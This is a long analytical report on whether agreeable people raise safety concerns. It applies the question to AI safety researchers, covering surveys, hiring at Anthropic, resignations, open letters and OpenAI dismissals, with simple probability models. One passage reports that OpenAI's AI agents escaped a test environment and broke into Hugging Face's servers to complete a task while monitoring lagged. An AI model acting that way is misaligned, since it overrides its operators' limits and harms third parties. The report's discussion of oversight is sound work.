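The strongest evidence that employers filter for agreeableness concerns who stays, because Zimmerman's meta-analysis covered actual departures. Interviewers clearly want agreeable people, but these studies didn't measure how well they succeed in hiring them, and firms like those Rivera studied may care more about similarity. There is almost no evidence on whether disagreeable people avoid applying. The pay gap gives disagreeable people a reason to stay. Together, these pressures probably make the staff of many workplaces somewhat more agreeable than the pool of people who could work there, with exceptions where the leaders are combative.

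A safety team would lose less by selecting for agreeable people than many people assume, because in Fischer's comparison, agreeable witnesses were about as likely as others to report wrongdoing they had recognised. The team might still lose some people who are quicker to see wrongdoing, and perhaps some who find it easier to refuse a manager's order.

Removing or sidelining people for having objected is potentially worse, because these people have shown that they will speak up, whatever their temperament. Retaliation is common enough for this to matter, even on the lower estimates, but none of these surveys counted how many people left because of it. Fischer's recall study and the Australian survey also missed anyone who had been driven out of work altogether. To measure the loss, an employer would have to identify the people who kept quiet about the same problems that others raised, then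 compare how long each group stayed afterwards.

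## Are AI safety researchers agreeable, and what do AI companies hire for?

AI safety researchers do not seem to be unusually agreeable. The main evidence comes from two surveys run in 2024 by AE Studio, a for-profit company that works on alignment. One surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The other surveyed about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many alignment researchers also belong to this movement, so AE Studio intended the second survey for people who did no technical alignment work.

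It recruited almost everyone by posting on two online forums that both groups read, and it gave $40 to charity for each eligible person who answered. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes and covered the Big Five, moral values, attitudes to risk and opinions about the field.

The effective altruists scored higher in agreeableness than the general population, while the alignment researchers scored slightly lower, though that second difference could be due to chance. The test AE Studio reported implies that the two groups differ by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34), so a randomly chosen effective altruist would be more agreeable than a randomly chosen alignment researcher about 59% of the time. Both groups were more extraverted, conscientious, neurotic and open than the general population. In other workplaces, extraverted and conscientious people tend to speak up more.

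With 125 people, chance can move an average by about 0.18 standard deviations in either direction. Since these researchers averaged slightly below the public, the field is unlikely to be more than 0.18 standard deviations above it, if the respondents were typical. About nine in ten respondents were men, and most were under 30. Women tend to score higher than men on agreeableness, so a group with this many men could average a little below the public without being less agreeable than other young men.

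Both groups scored low on traditionalism, a set of moral values that includes respect for authority. This may matter more than their agreeableness if a manager orders them to approve a bad test, because in Caspar's experiment, volunteers who valued authority more refused fewer orders. But objecting to a manager is risky, and fewer than 15% of either group had a strong taste for risk.

### Were these the right people?

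One reader who started the survey but didn't finish it doubted that it had reached the people most of us would call alignment researchers. He expected busy, senior people to skip a questionnaire from a little-known company or answer it less than candidly, leaving mostly junior people less involved in the field.

AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Those who named their employers included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. AE Studio also argued that $40 for 15 minutes, or $160 an hour, should have been enough to interest busy people who give to charity anyway.

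This answers the charge that the respondents were hardly researchers, but not the whole objection. An organisation was listed if even one employee took part, so the list doesn't show how many respondents worked at the large AI companies. About 18% of the researchers, or some 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, so many of these organisations were probably small. The survey also paid people by giving to charity, which might have attracted kinder people than average. If it did, the true average for agreeableness would be lower than the one AE Studio found, and the field would be even less likely to be full of agreeable people.

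### Warm and quarrelsome

An older and larger survey suggests that the choice of questions affected the result. About 1,500 people answered the agreeableness questions in an optional personality section of the 2018 EA Survey, which covered effective altruists. They came out less agreeable than the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey. The EA Survey also compared them with members of the public of the same age and sex, and the differences it reported were in conscientiousness and neuroticism, not agreeableness.

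The EA Survey measured agreeableness with two items, which asked whether people were "sympathetic, warm" and whether they were "critical, quarrelsome". The second counted against them. AE Studio's questionnaire had no item like the second, and its staff suggested that this explained most of the gap. The gap might also exist because AE Studio's effective altruists were more committed, since it looked for people who spent at least five hours a week on a cause. The EA Survey's analysts tested this by examining about 250 of their own respondents who spent that much time. These people were slightly more agreeable than the other respondents, but still closer to them than to AE Studio's sample. The surveys were also six years apart, though the movement's mix of ages and sexes had barely changed.

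A fair number of effective altruists described themselves as both warm and quarrelsome. One of the analysts thought this matched the movement's reputation for being altruistic and happy to disagree bluntly. The survey item that included "quarrelsome" also included "critical", and AE Studio's staff wondered whether people in a movement devoted to ideas had taken that to mean thinking critically. The item would then partly measure openness, but answers to it had almost no correlation with answers to either openness item (-0.001 for both).

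If alignment researchers resemble effective altruists in this respect, a single agreeableness score is a poor guide to whether they would object to something. AE Studio's score would mostly reflect how warm they are, and Zhao and colleagues found that compassion and politeness, the two halves of agreeableness, can lead to different behaviour. A warm but quarrelsome researcher might readily warn her manager about a faulty test. However, two items can't establish how common such people are, and the EA Survey was not about AI safety researchers.

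Both surveys also predate much of the field's recent growth. People who took up alignment when it was small and obscure had to be willing to hold an unusual opinion. Those who have joined since may be more conventional, because the work now pays better and is more respectable.

### Anthropic's culture interview

The surveys can't show what happens when a company chooses among researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its hiring in some detail. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on culture, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

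Every candidate has a culture interview. Daniela Amodei, his sister and the company's president, says Anthropic has held these interviews "since day one" (Bain Capital Ventures, *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth*, 2024). She advises founders to write down the qualities they value and assess candidates for them as objectively as possible. Otherwise, she warns, interviewers will hire people because they like them and see themselves in them, as Rivera found interviewers doing at banks and law firms.

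In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, recorded in January 2026, Amodei says that Anthropic interviews candidates for integrity, collaboration and commitment to the company's mission. Only collaboration is close to agreeableness, and she says that Anthropic looks for the ability to work well with others "more than ever". Interviewers judge integrity by whether candidates have made difficult decisions to stand up for their values, which favours people who have already suffered for objecting to something.

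Axios' *Scoop* reports that, in the interview, an employee nominated for the task asks candidates about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant also had to say how he would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them, which could explain the difference. Not fully scripting the questions also leaves interviewers some room to favour people they like.

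The question about the stock is hypothetical, like the hospital scenario in Fischer and Gollwitzer's study, and job candidates have an even stronger reason than the study's participants to give the answer that makes them look good. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching, which the founder of one coaching company told Bloomberg could raise a salary by $200,000. Asking about a real quandary is more informative, because the candidate has to describe something she did and answer further questions about it. Exponent, which sells interview preparation, advises candidates to expect several minutes of questions about a single answer. But a candidate can still choose a flattering example, and the interviewer has no easy way to check it.

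One candidate disagreed with the premise. In an anonymous post that Axios quotes, he said he had told the interviewer that he would not be happy if the stock went to zero, because he wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". If this is accurate, the interviewer may have penalized him for saying what he thought, which would make the question worse at finding people who will speak up. Or the interviewer may have been using the question as intended, since an employee who would mind losing his shares has a reason to keep quiet about a fault that could delay a launch. A single post by someone who may have been disappointed isn't enough evidence to tell which.

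Anthropic also doesn't negotiate pay, according to Axios. In most companies, disagreeable people earn more, possibly because they bargain harder. A fixed offer removes that advantage, so Anthropic may be slightly less attractive to people who negotiate well, though not necessarily to people who argue about safety.

Other AI developers may look for different people than Anthropic does. Researchers may also misjudge what their peers value. In AE Studio's surveys, respondents overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much it valued hard work, collaboration and people skills. A manager who hires for what she thinks her peers want might therefore give too much weight to intelligence and too little to getting along with others.

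### Low ego

*The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Anthropic prefers people with a "low ego". Boris Cherny, the head of the company's coding product, says he wants people who can try an idea that may turn out to be bad and accept that "it's okay to be wrong". He also likes empiricists, who will drop a brilliant idea when a customer tells them it doesn't work. Both descriptions are about admitting mistakes, though "low ego" can also sound like a preference for people who won't make trouble. The preference isn't peculiar to AI, since Burleigh also quotes the head of a soda brand and a former Chanel executive, who both avoid big egos.

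Modesty, the trait closest to low ego, is part of honesty-humility rather than agreeableness, so a modest person may still be stubborn or quick to anger. In Fischer's comparison, honesty-humility predicted whistleblowing better than agreeableness did. If that carries over to AI companies, hiring for modesty could bring in slightly more people who report wrongdoing. But people low in honesty-humility are more willing to flatter others to get what they want, so they may be the best at acting humble in an interview.

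Being willing to admit a mistake could also lead a researcher to drop a warning. Suppose the researcher with the faulty safety test tells her manager about it, and he says she has misunderstood the scoring program. If she has a low ego, she may be quicker to believe him. That is good if he shows her the data, as Cherny's empiricists would want, but not if he only sounds confident.

Cherny was also talking about launching products. An employee who feels safe trying an idea that may fail doesn't necessarily feel safe raising what might be a false alarm, since it could delay a launch and annoy everyone who worked on it. Liang and colleagues found that psychological safety was the best predictor of warnings. So a safety team's managers need to forgive false alarms as readily as failed ideas.

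### Kind but direct

Anthropic says it wants people to disagree. In the Sixth Street interview, Daniela Amodei describes the staff as "kind but direct" and says the company's leaders tell one another when they think a decision is wrong. This sometimes slows decisions. She defines low politics as being willing to have uncomfortable conversations, and says the company has "no tolerance" for people who avoid them by going behind a colleague's back.

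A rule like this should be easier for blunt people to follow than for polite ones. In Milgram's experiments, people obeyed far more often when refusing meant a direct clash with the experimenter. The rule might also make a researcher hesitate to go over her manager's head, even after she has told him what she thinks and he has refused to act. Anthropic's open "notebooks" on Slack, where leaders post their thoughts and employees can comment, may help people who find it hard to object face to face by letting them do it in writing.

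On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic asks employees to assume good intentions "even in disagreement". This is closer to agreeableness in the HEXACO sense, and it could have a drawback, since agreeable employees in Fischer's recall study were less likely to say they had seen wrongdoing. But a researcher who takes a false result for an honest mistake can still report the mistake, and her colleagues may more easily accept a correction that doesn't accuse anyone.

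The same page tells employees that "none of us are bystanders" in the mission. Acting on this could matter more than whom managers hire, since Kakkar and colleagues found that people's dispositions made less difference to whether they spoke up when their jobs called for it.

These are all the company's descriptions of itself. Daniela Amodei says that Anthropic often asks its staff to describe the culture and that they mention integrity and directness, but people who have passed a culture interview know which words the company likes. She made a similar point in the Bain Capital Ventures talk, warning that one person's idea of kind is another person's idea of direct. A stronger test would compare people's culture interview scores with how often they later raised concerns that their managers didn't want to hear.

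### Commitment to the mission

Mission alignment is less like a personality trait than like felt responsibility, the attitude to work that best predicted voice in the meta-analysis by Chamberlin and colleagues. In the study by Liang and colleagues, however, a similar sense of obligation best predicted suggestions, not warnings. Employees who care about the mission may have ideas for making a model safer but still not want to be the one who stops its release.

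It also depends on what they think the mission is. Anthropic's careers page describes it as a shared purpose that lets people "act swiftly together" and as the final arbiter in decisions. A researcher who thinks the mission is to protect the public has a strong reason to delay a launch when a test is faulty. One who thinks the world will be safer if Anthropic stays ahead of its competitors might think the delay is itself dangerous. Both would describe themselves as aligned with the mission, and the question about the stock wouldn't tell them apart, because it distinguishes people who care about the mission from people who care about money.

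Dario Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source quoted by Axios. Anthropic grew from seven people at its founding to about 2,500 by January 2026. The founders had more or less chosen one another. Daniela Amodei said all seven had worked at OpenAI and left to build a company that put safety first (McDowell, 2026). They already knew how to give each other feedback, and she and her brother Dario had been "fighting and getting over it for almost 40 years". That kind of trust is harder to find when interviewing a stranger.

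### People who stay away or leave

AI companies can only hire from the people who apply. In AE Studio's survey, more than 60% of alignment researchers agreed with pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Some of them work at AI companies, but others presumably don't apply because they think the companies are reckless. A company could then end up with people who trust it, whatever their temperament, as in Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model. Such people may be slower to see a faulty test as part of a larger problem.

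Others join and then leave. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explains that he was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He believes competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. He is still working on the problem, and METR may benefit, but he can no longer object in Anthropic's meetings.

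In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter published in October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told researchers who truly put safety first that it was time to leave the leading AI companies. He argues that safety work there isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that a company must build powerful AI first because its rivals, or China, would handle it worse.

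Bengio also cites his own experience of playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. If he is right that this is common, staying at a company could make a researcher less likely to notice a problem. Bengio does have an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, which the letter says needs more people.

One argument for staying is that employees have far more information and resources than the public, as Bengio concedes. The researcher in the earlier example could report the faulty test only because she worked where she could see it. If the most worried researchers leave, the company will probably still launch its models, with fewer people left to object. Those who stay can also speak up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports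 that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, important staff who still worked there publicly supported his view.

Which side is right depends largely on whether managers act on warnings from staff. If they do, a worried researcher probably achieves more by staying. If they don't, her work may mainly make the company look more careful than it is, and she could do more at an outside evaluator or a non-profit. The answer could easily vary with the company and with whether the researcher can delay a launch or only write a memo.

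Coxon, whom Bengio quotes from *Time*, described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. His account suggests that many of those who stay are neither loyal nor timid. Similarly, employees at the US military base who kept quiet about wrongdoing mostly thought that nothing could be done, a conclusion that a blunt researcher can reach as easily as an agreeable one.

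## Who has spoken up at AI companies, and what followed?

Executives at OpenAI appear to have dismissed at least one warning that later proved important. In July 2026, the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives, who wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

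The lawmakers took this account from *The New York Times* and noted that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August. If the account is right, these two people did what a safety team exists to do, and their warnings made no difference until after the break-in. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident with new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

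The public would probably never have heard of this warning if nothing had gone wrong. In most of the better-known cases, people took their concerns outside the company.

### Resigning with a warning

Jacob Coxon announced on 7 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching how to train AI models, rather than checking their safety. Nolan reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought staff at Anthropic understood the danger but raced anyway because they expected any rival to be less careful. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the break-in at Hugging Face contributed to his decision to leave.

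His post drew more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill. The speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

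David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned about four weeks after Coxon and explained why in *The Atlantic*. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues work hard and try to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

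In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra, its most capable model, because the new version had failed the company's own safety tests. The failed tests are enough to explain this decision without Robinson's essay. The decision also suggests that bad news from inside the company sometimes stops a launch.

It isn't clear how much Coxon or Robinson had raised with their managers before they left, or what their resignations changed. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. By early October, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman had backed him. But the break-in, a letter from more than a thousand employees and Coxon's post all came within about ten weeks, and any of them could have prompted these steps.

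Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Jan Leike left that year for Anthropic and wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In a post about leaving OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), Steven Adler wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He argued that when some companies cut corners, even those trying to be careful feel pressure to speed up. Coxon made a similar argument about 20 months later. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported more resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. Since the message was not new, Coxon probably reached so many people partly because the break-in had just given them a concrete example.

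Coxon is a whistleblower only in a loose sense, because he mainly complained about a race that the companies run fairly openly, and people disagree about whether it is wrong.

### Open letters

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. According to VentureBeat, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes two of these, which were to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

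About half of the signers stayed anonymous. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies who are thinking of speaking up, names seven signers. Six had already left the company they had worked for, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, was still at Google DeepMind. So the signers who were still at OpenAI seem to have stayed anonymous.

One reason for caution was that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company, refused to sign, which put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's wealth. He then described the agreement on an online forum. According to a post on the same forum, which AIWI cites, such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

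OpenAI gave way and said it would release past employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, another signer, credited the company for the change but said that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The release may also have been slow to reach people, since only five former employees had publicly confirmed theirs, according to the forum post.

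Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

The letter's weakness was that readers had to take the seriousness of its concerns on trust. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signers for calling the company reckless without offering many details. The signers would presumably answer that the lack of detail was the point of the letter, because they said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns outside the company.

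Some of the same people spoke up again in 2025, when OpenAI was trying to restructure and reduce its non-profit parent's control. Twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them comment on a lawsuit against the company. Fortune reported that several of them, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Adler, signed an open letter about the change less than two weeks later. A list of public protests at AI companies can therefore overstate how many people protest.

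More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, and Nolan puts the number at over 1,300. They asked for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic signed, and 394 of all the signers worked at OpenAI.

Signing was probably safer than in 2024. Punishing 394 people for the same act is hard, and the signers asked for something that would bind every company rather than accusing their own employer of wrongdoing. In this respect the letter was closer to promotive voice than to a warning about a particular fault.

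Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly because staff were increasingly concerned, while they investigated what their models had done. The pause was limited, since OpenAI said it had begun training a model much more powerful than Astra on 28 August. By late October, according to the House Democrats, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

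### Speaking up while still employed

Two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon within two days of his resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, agreed with Coxon that Anthropic's staff believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. He also admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

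Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align such systems, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

If Marks is right, the usual picture of a worried junior researcher and a complacent boss doesn't fit Anthropic very well. An employee there who says AI is dangerous is agreeing with her bosses. Telling them not to release a particular model next week would take more nerve, and neither post did that. Still, Hubinger's admission is unusual, because few companies would be happy for a senior employee to announce that the company has no plan for its product's main danger.

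### Anonymous disclosures

Many employees speak to journalists anonymously. AIWI found sixteen such cases between March 2025 and February 2026, six of them at OpenAI and five at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. One of these cases involved more than 30 current and former xAI workers, who said that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it.

Some of the disclosures resemble the example of the faulty safety test. In April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days, and that testers had worked on earlier versions of the models than the ones it released. A disclosure about Meta had a clearer effect. In August 2025, the public learned that an internal document, approved by Meta's legal team and chief ethicist, allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. Afterwards,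 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

AIWI says that in all sixteen cases internal channels did not exist, were inadequate, or were part of the problem. This doesn't show that every source tried to raise the matter internally first.

Anonymity also gives limited protection. According to a February 2026 disclosure, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and messages. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and work out who had seen the leaked information.

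AIWI compares these cases with those of six people who gave their names, and the table follows its account. The first five either worked at companies whose main business is not AI or raised problems before the recent boom, so only Kokotajlo's case comes from one of today's specialised AI developers.

| Insider | Company | Concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | The company hid evidence that its products caused harm | Her testimony influenced EU and UK laws on online safety |
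| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | He resigned after a month of asking questions inside; Google ended the project |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Safety, including self-driving technology | He contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles and won two legal cases, but cannot find work |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | An image generator that made violent and sexual pictures | Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on sale |
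| Timnit Gebru | Google | Risks of AI, in a paper that executives blocked | She lost her job; Google reorganised its work on AI ethics |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Agreements that silenced former staff | OpenAI said it would release past staff from them |

All six tried internal channels first, like nearly all the public-interest whistleblowers in the Australian survey. AIWI also found that the company changed something in every case. The six cases show that one person can make a difference, but not how often, because AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70 and a disclosure that achieved nothing is less likely to become well known. AIWI also wants to help insiders decide whether to speak up, and it did not ask the companies for their side.

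The results for the six themselves were mixed. Three founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company after criticising it. Krupski, who remains unemployed, received only about £10,000 in compensation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Both had also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

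The trouble seems to have started on 1 September, when *The Information* published an article about the design of Astra. The design reportedly improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises an account in *The Wall Street Journal*, according to which the company's security team called the three into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

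It found that they had exchanged messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the independent AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and had set some of the messages to disappear. OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its model designs. The company had reason to be nervous, since the authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Nobody has suggested that the three were involved in the bugging.

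OpenAI says publicly that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. A research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, or how.

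The three deny any misconduct, and each reports being told a different reason. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the break-in. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

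Balesni says the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. Wang says OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting work, and that the IT department never removed it, although she asked them to when she no longer needed it.

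On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny that they were the source for *The Information*. They write that until the week of their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns, disagree openly and consult outside experts. Now, they say, former colleagues are "afraid to speak" because nobody knows what conduct could get them dismissed. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

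The two accounts are at least partly compatible. The three may have broken a rule about information, even with good motives, and OpenAI may also have been stricter with them because they were a nuisance. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, they had campaigned inside the company to keep its models' reasoning visible and open to outside scrutiny. The best test would be whether OpenAI has dismissed people who committed similar breaches but had not pressed it about safety.

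The disappearing messages won't prove much either. Leakers use them, but so do many people who simply want privacy, and neither side can cite messages that no longer exist. OpenAI had also allowed researchers from two organisations, one of them Greenblatt's employer, to examine internal records about the break-in. It may therefore have been hard to tell which contact was approved and which was forbidden, though this wouldn't excuse sharing designs unrelated to the investigation.

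The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The three deny disclosing anything they shouldn't have, which would mean they were not whistleblowers in the strict sense. They argued for a policy inside the company and talked to outsiders as part of their work. In their letter of 29 October, the lawmakers asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to do so in future. OpenAI had until 13 November to respond, and no reply seems to have become public.

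Remaining staff who believe their colleagues lost their jobs for talking to an evaluator may be careful about talking to evaluators themselves, even if the real reason was something else. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not giving details, but its silence makes this belief harder to correct. So far the main evidence that people are afraid comes from the three themselves, who have an interest in saying so. One rough check would be to count how many OpenAI employees sign the next letter like the one 394 of them signed in July.

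In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### What the cases can show about disposition

Nobody has published personality scores for any of these people, so the cases can't show whether those who speak up at AI companies are less agreeable than their colleagues. A blunt resignation letter is poor evidence of a blunt temperament, because its writer may have spent weeks on the wording and may have been patient and polite in every meeting before that.

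Even a full set of scores would not show whether disagreeable people speak up more. Suppose that eight of ten well-known critics of AI companies turned out to be less agreeable than average. Disagreeable people might speak up more, but they might also be more willing to give interviews once they have spoken up, or agreeable people might more often raise a concern privately and get what they want. If a researcher warns her manager about a faulty test and he delays the launch, there is no resignation or open letter for a journalist to report. Public cases therefore mostly involve people whose private warnings failed or who never gave one.

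The known cases at AI companies leave out people who saw a problem and stayed silent. Fischer could compare whistleblowers with silent witnesses because his survey asked everyone what they had seen. At AI companies, nobody knows how many employees saw the same things as Kokotajlo or the insiders who described rushed safety tests. Money also affects who speaks up, since someone with savings can more easily afford to resign or risk losing shares.

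The warning about monitoring at OpenAI comes closest to allowing a comparison between people who spoke up and people who knew but didn't, because only a limited number of people can have known how the company tested its newest models. But suppose 52 people knew, two of them warned executives, and all 52 filled in a questionnaire. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 1.4 standard deviations, more than twice the largest difference Fischer found for any trait.

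The timing of the cases is more informative. Coxon worked at the two companies for three years before he spoke out, and many who signed the July letter had presumably been worried for some time. Their temperaments probably didn't change much in the summer of 2026, but their circumstances did. AI agents had broken into another company, and hundreds of colleagues had signed the same request. Disposition may affect who speaks up, but it can't explain why so many people did so within a few months.

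## How does the mix of dispositions change the chance that a problem is raised?

Usually only one member of a safety team needs to warn the manager. Even if agreeable people are a little quieter than others, a team of them may be nearly as likely as any other team to raise a problem, because the manager hears nothing only if every witness stays silent. How much their agreeableness lowers the chance depends on how many people have seen the problem and whether they wait for one another to speak. Simple arithmetic can show the effect, but its starting figures have to be illustrative because nobody has measured how often AI safety researchers report the faults they see.

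### Independent witnesses

Suppose five researchers have noticed that the scoring program marks dangerous answers as harmless, and each has a 30% chance of telling the manager. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance that someone speaks up is about 83%. In general, if n witnesses decide independently and each speaks up with chance p, the chance that at least one does is 1 - (1 - p)^n.

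The chance that a problem is raised depends heavily on how many people witness it. If each witness has the same 30% chance of speaking up, the manager remains uninformed 70% of the time with one witness, 49% with two, and only 3% with ten. A company that lets only two people see its test results, perhaps because it fears leaks, loses more warnings that way than it could through most hiring policies.

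### Hiring the most agreeable fifth

Now suppose the company hires the most agreeable 20% of its applicants and ignores everything else about them. If agreeableness follows a bell curve, the people it hires will average 1.4 standard deviations above the average applicant. Their average readiness to speak up then shifts by 1.4 times r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between agreeableness and readiness.

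Readiness here is a scale, and people speak up if they are above a certain line on it. If 30% of applicants would speak, the line is about 0.52 standard deviations above their average readiness. With an r of -0.1, average readiness is 0.14 standard deviations lower among those hired than among applicants. The line is then 0.66 above the average for those hired, and only about 25% of them would speak. The table gives the results for this and two other values of r. Its last column covers a much rarer act, such as taking a concern outside the company, which 2% of applicants would do.

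| r | One witness speaks | At least one of five speaks | At least three of five speak | One witness does something rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 83% | 16% | 2% |
| -0.1 | 25% | 77% | 11% | 1.4% |
| -0.3 | 16% | 59% | 3% | 0.5% |

The average r across Fischer's whistleblowing studies was close to zero. Together, the studies are consistent with an r as low as about -0.1, but it could as easily be positive. If r were +0.1, the same hiring policy would raise the chance of a warning from 83% to 88%. An r of -0.3 might apply if the manager has ordered everyone to keep quiet, since it is slightly stronger than the link between agreeableness and obedience in the French game show.

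The policy is also stricter than a real employer could probably manage. If interviewers' impressions correlated at 0.5 with candidates' true agreeableness, the shift would be half as large. An r of -0.1 would then reduce the chance of a warning only to about 80%.

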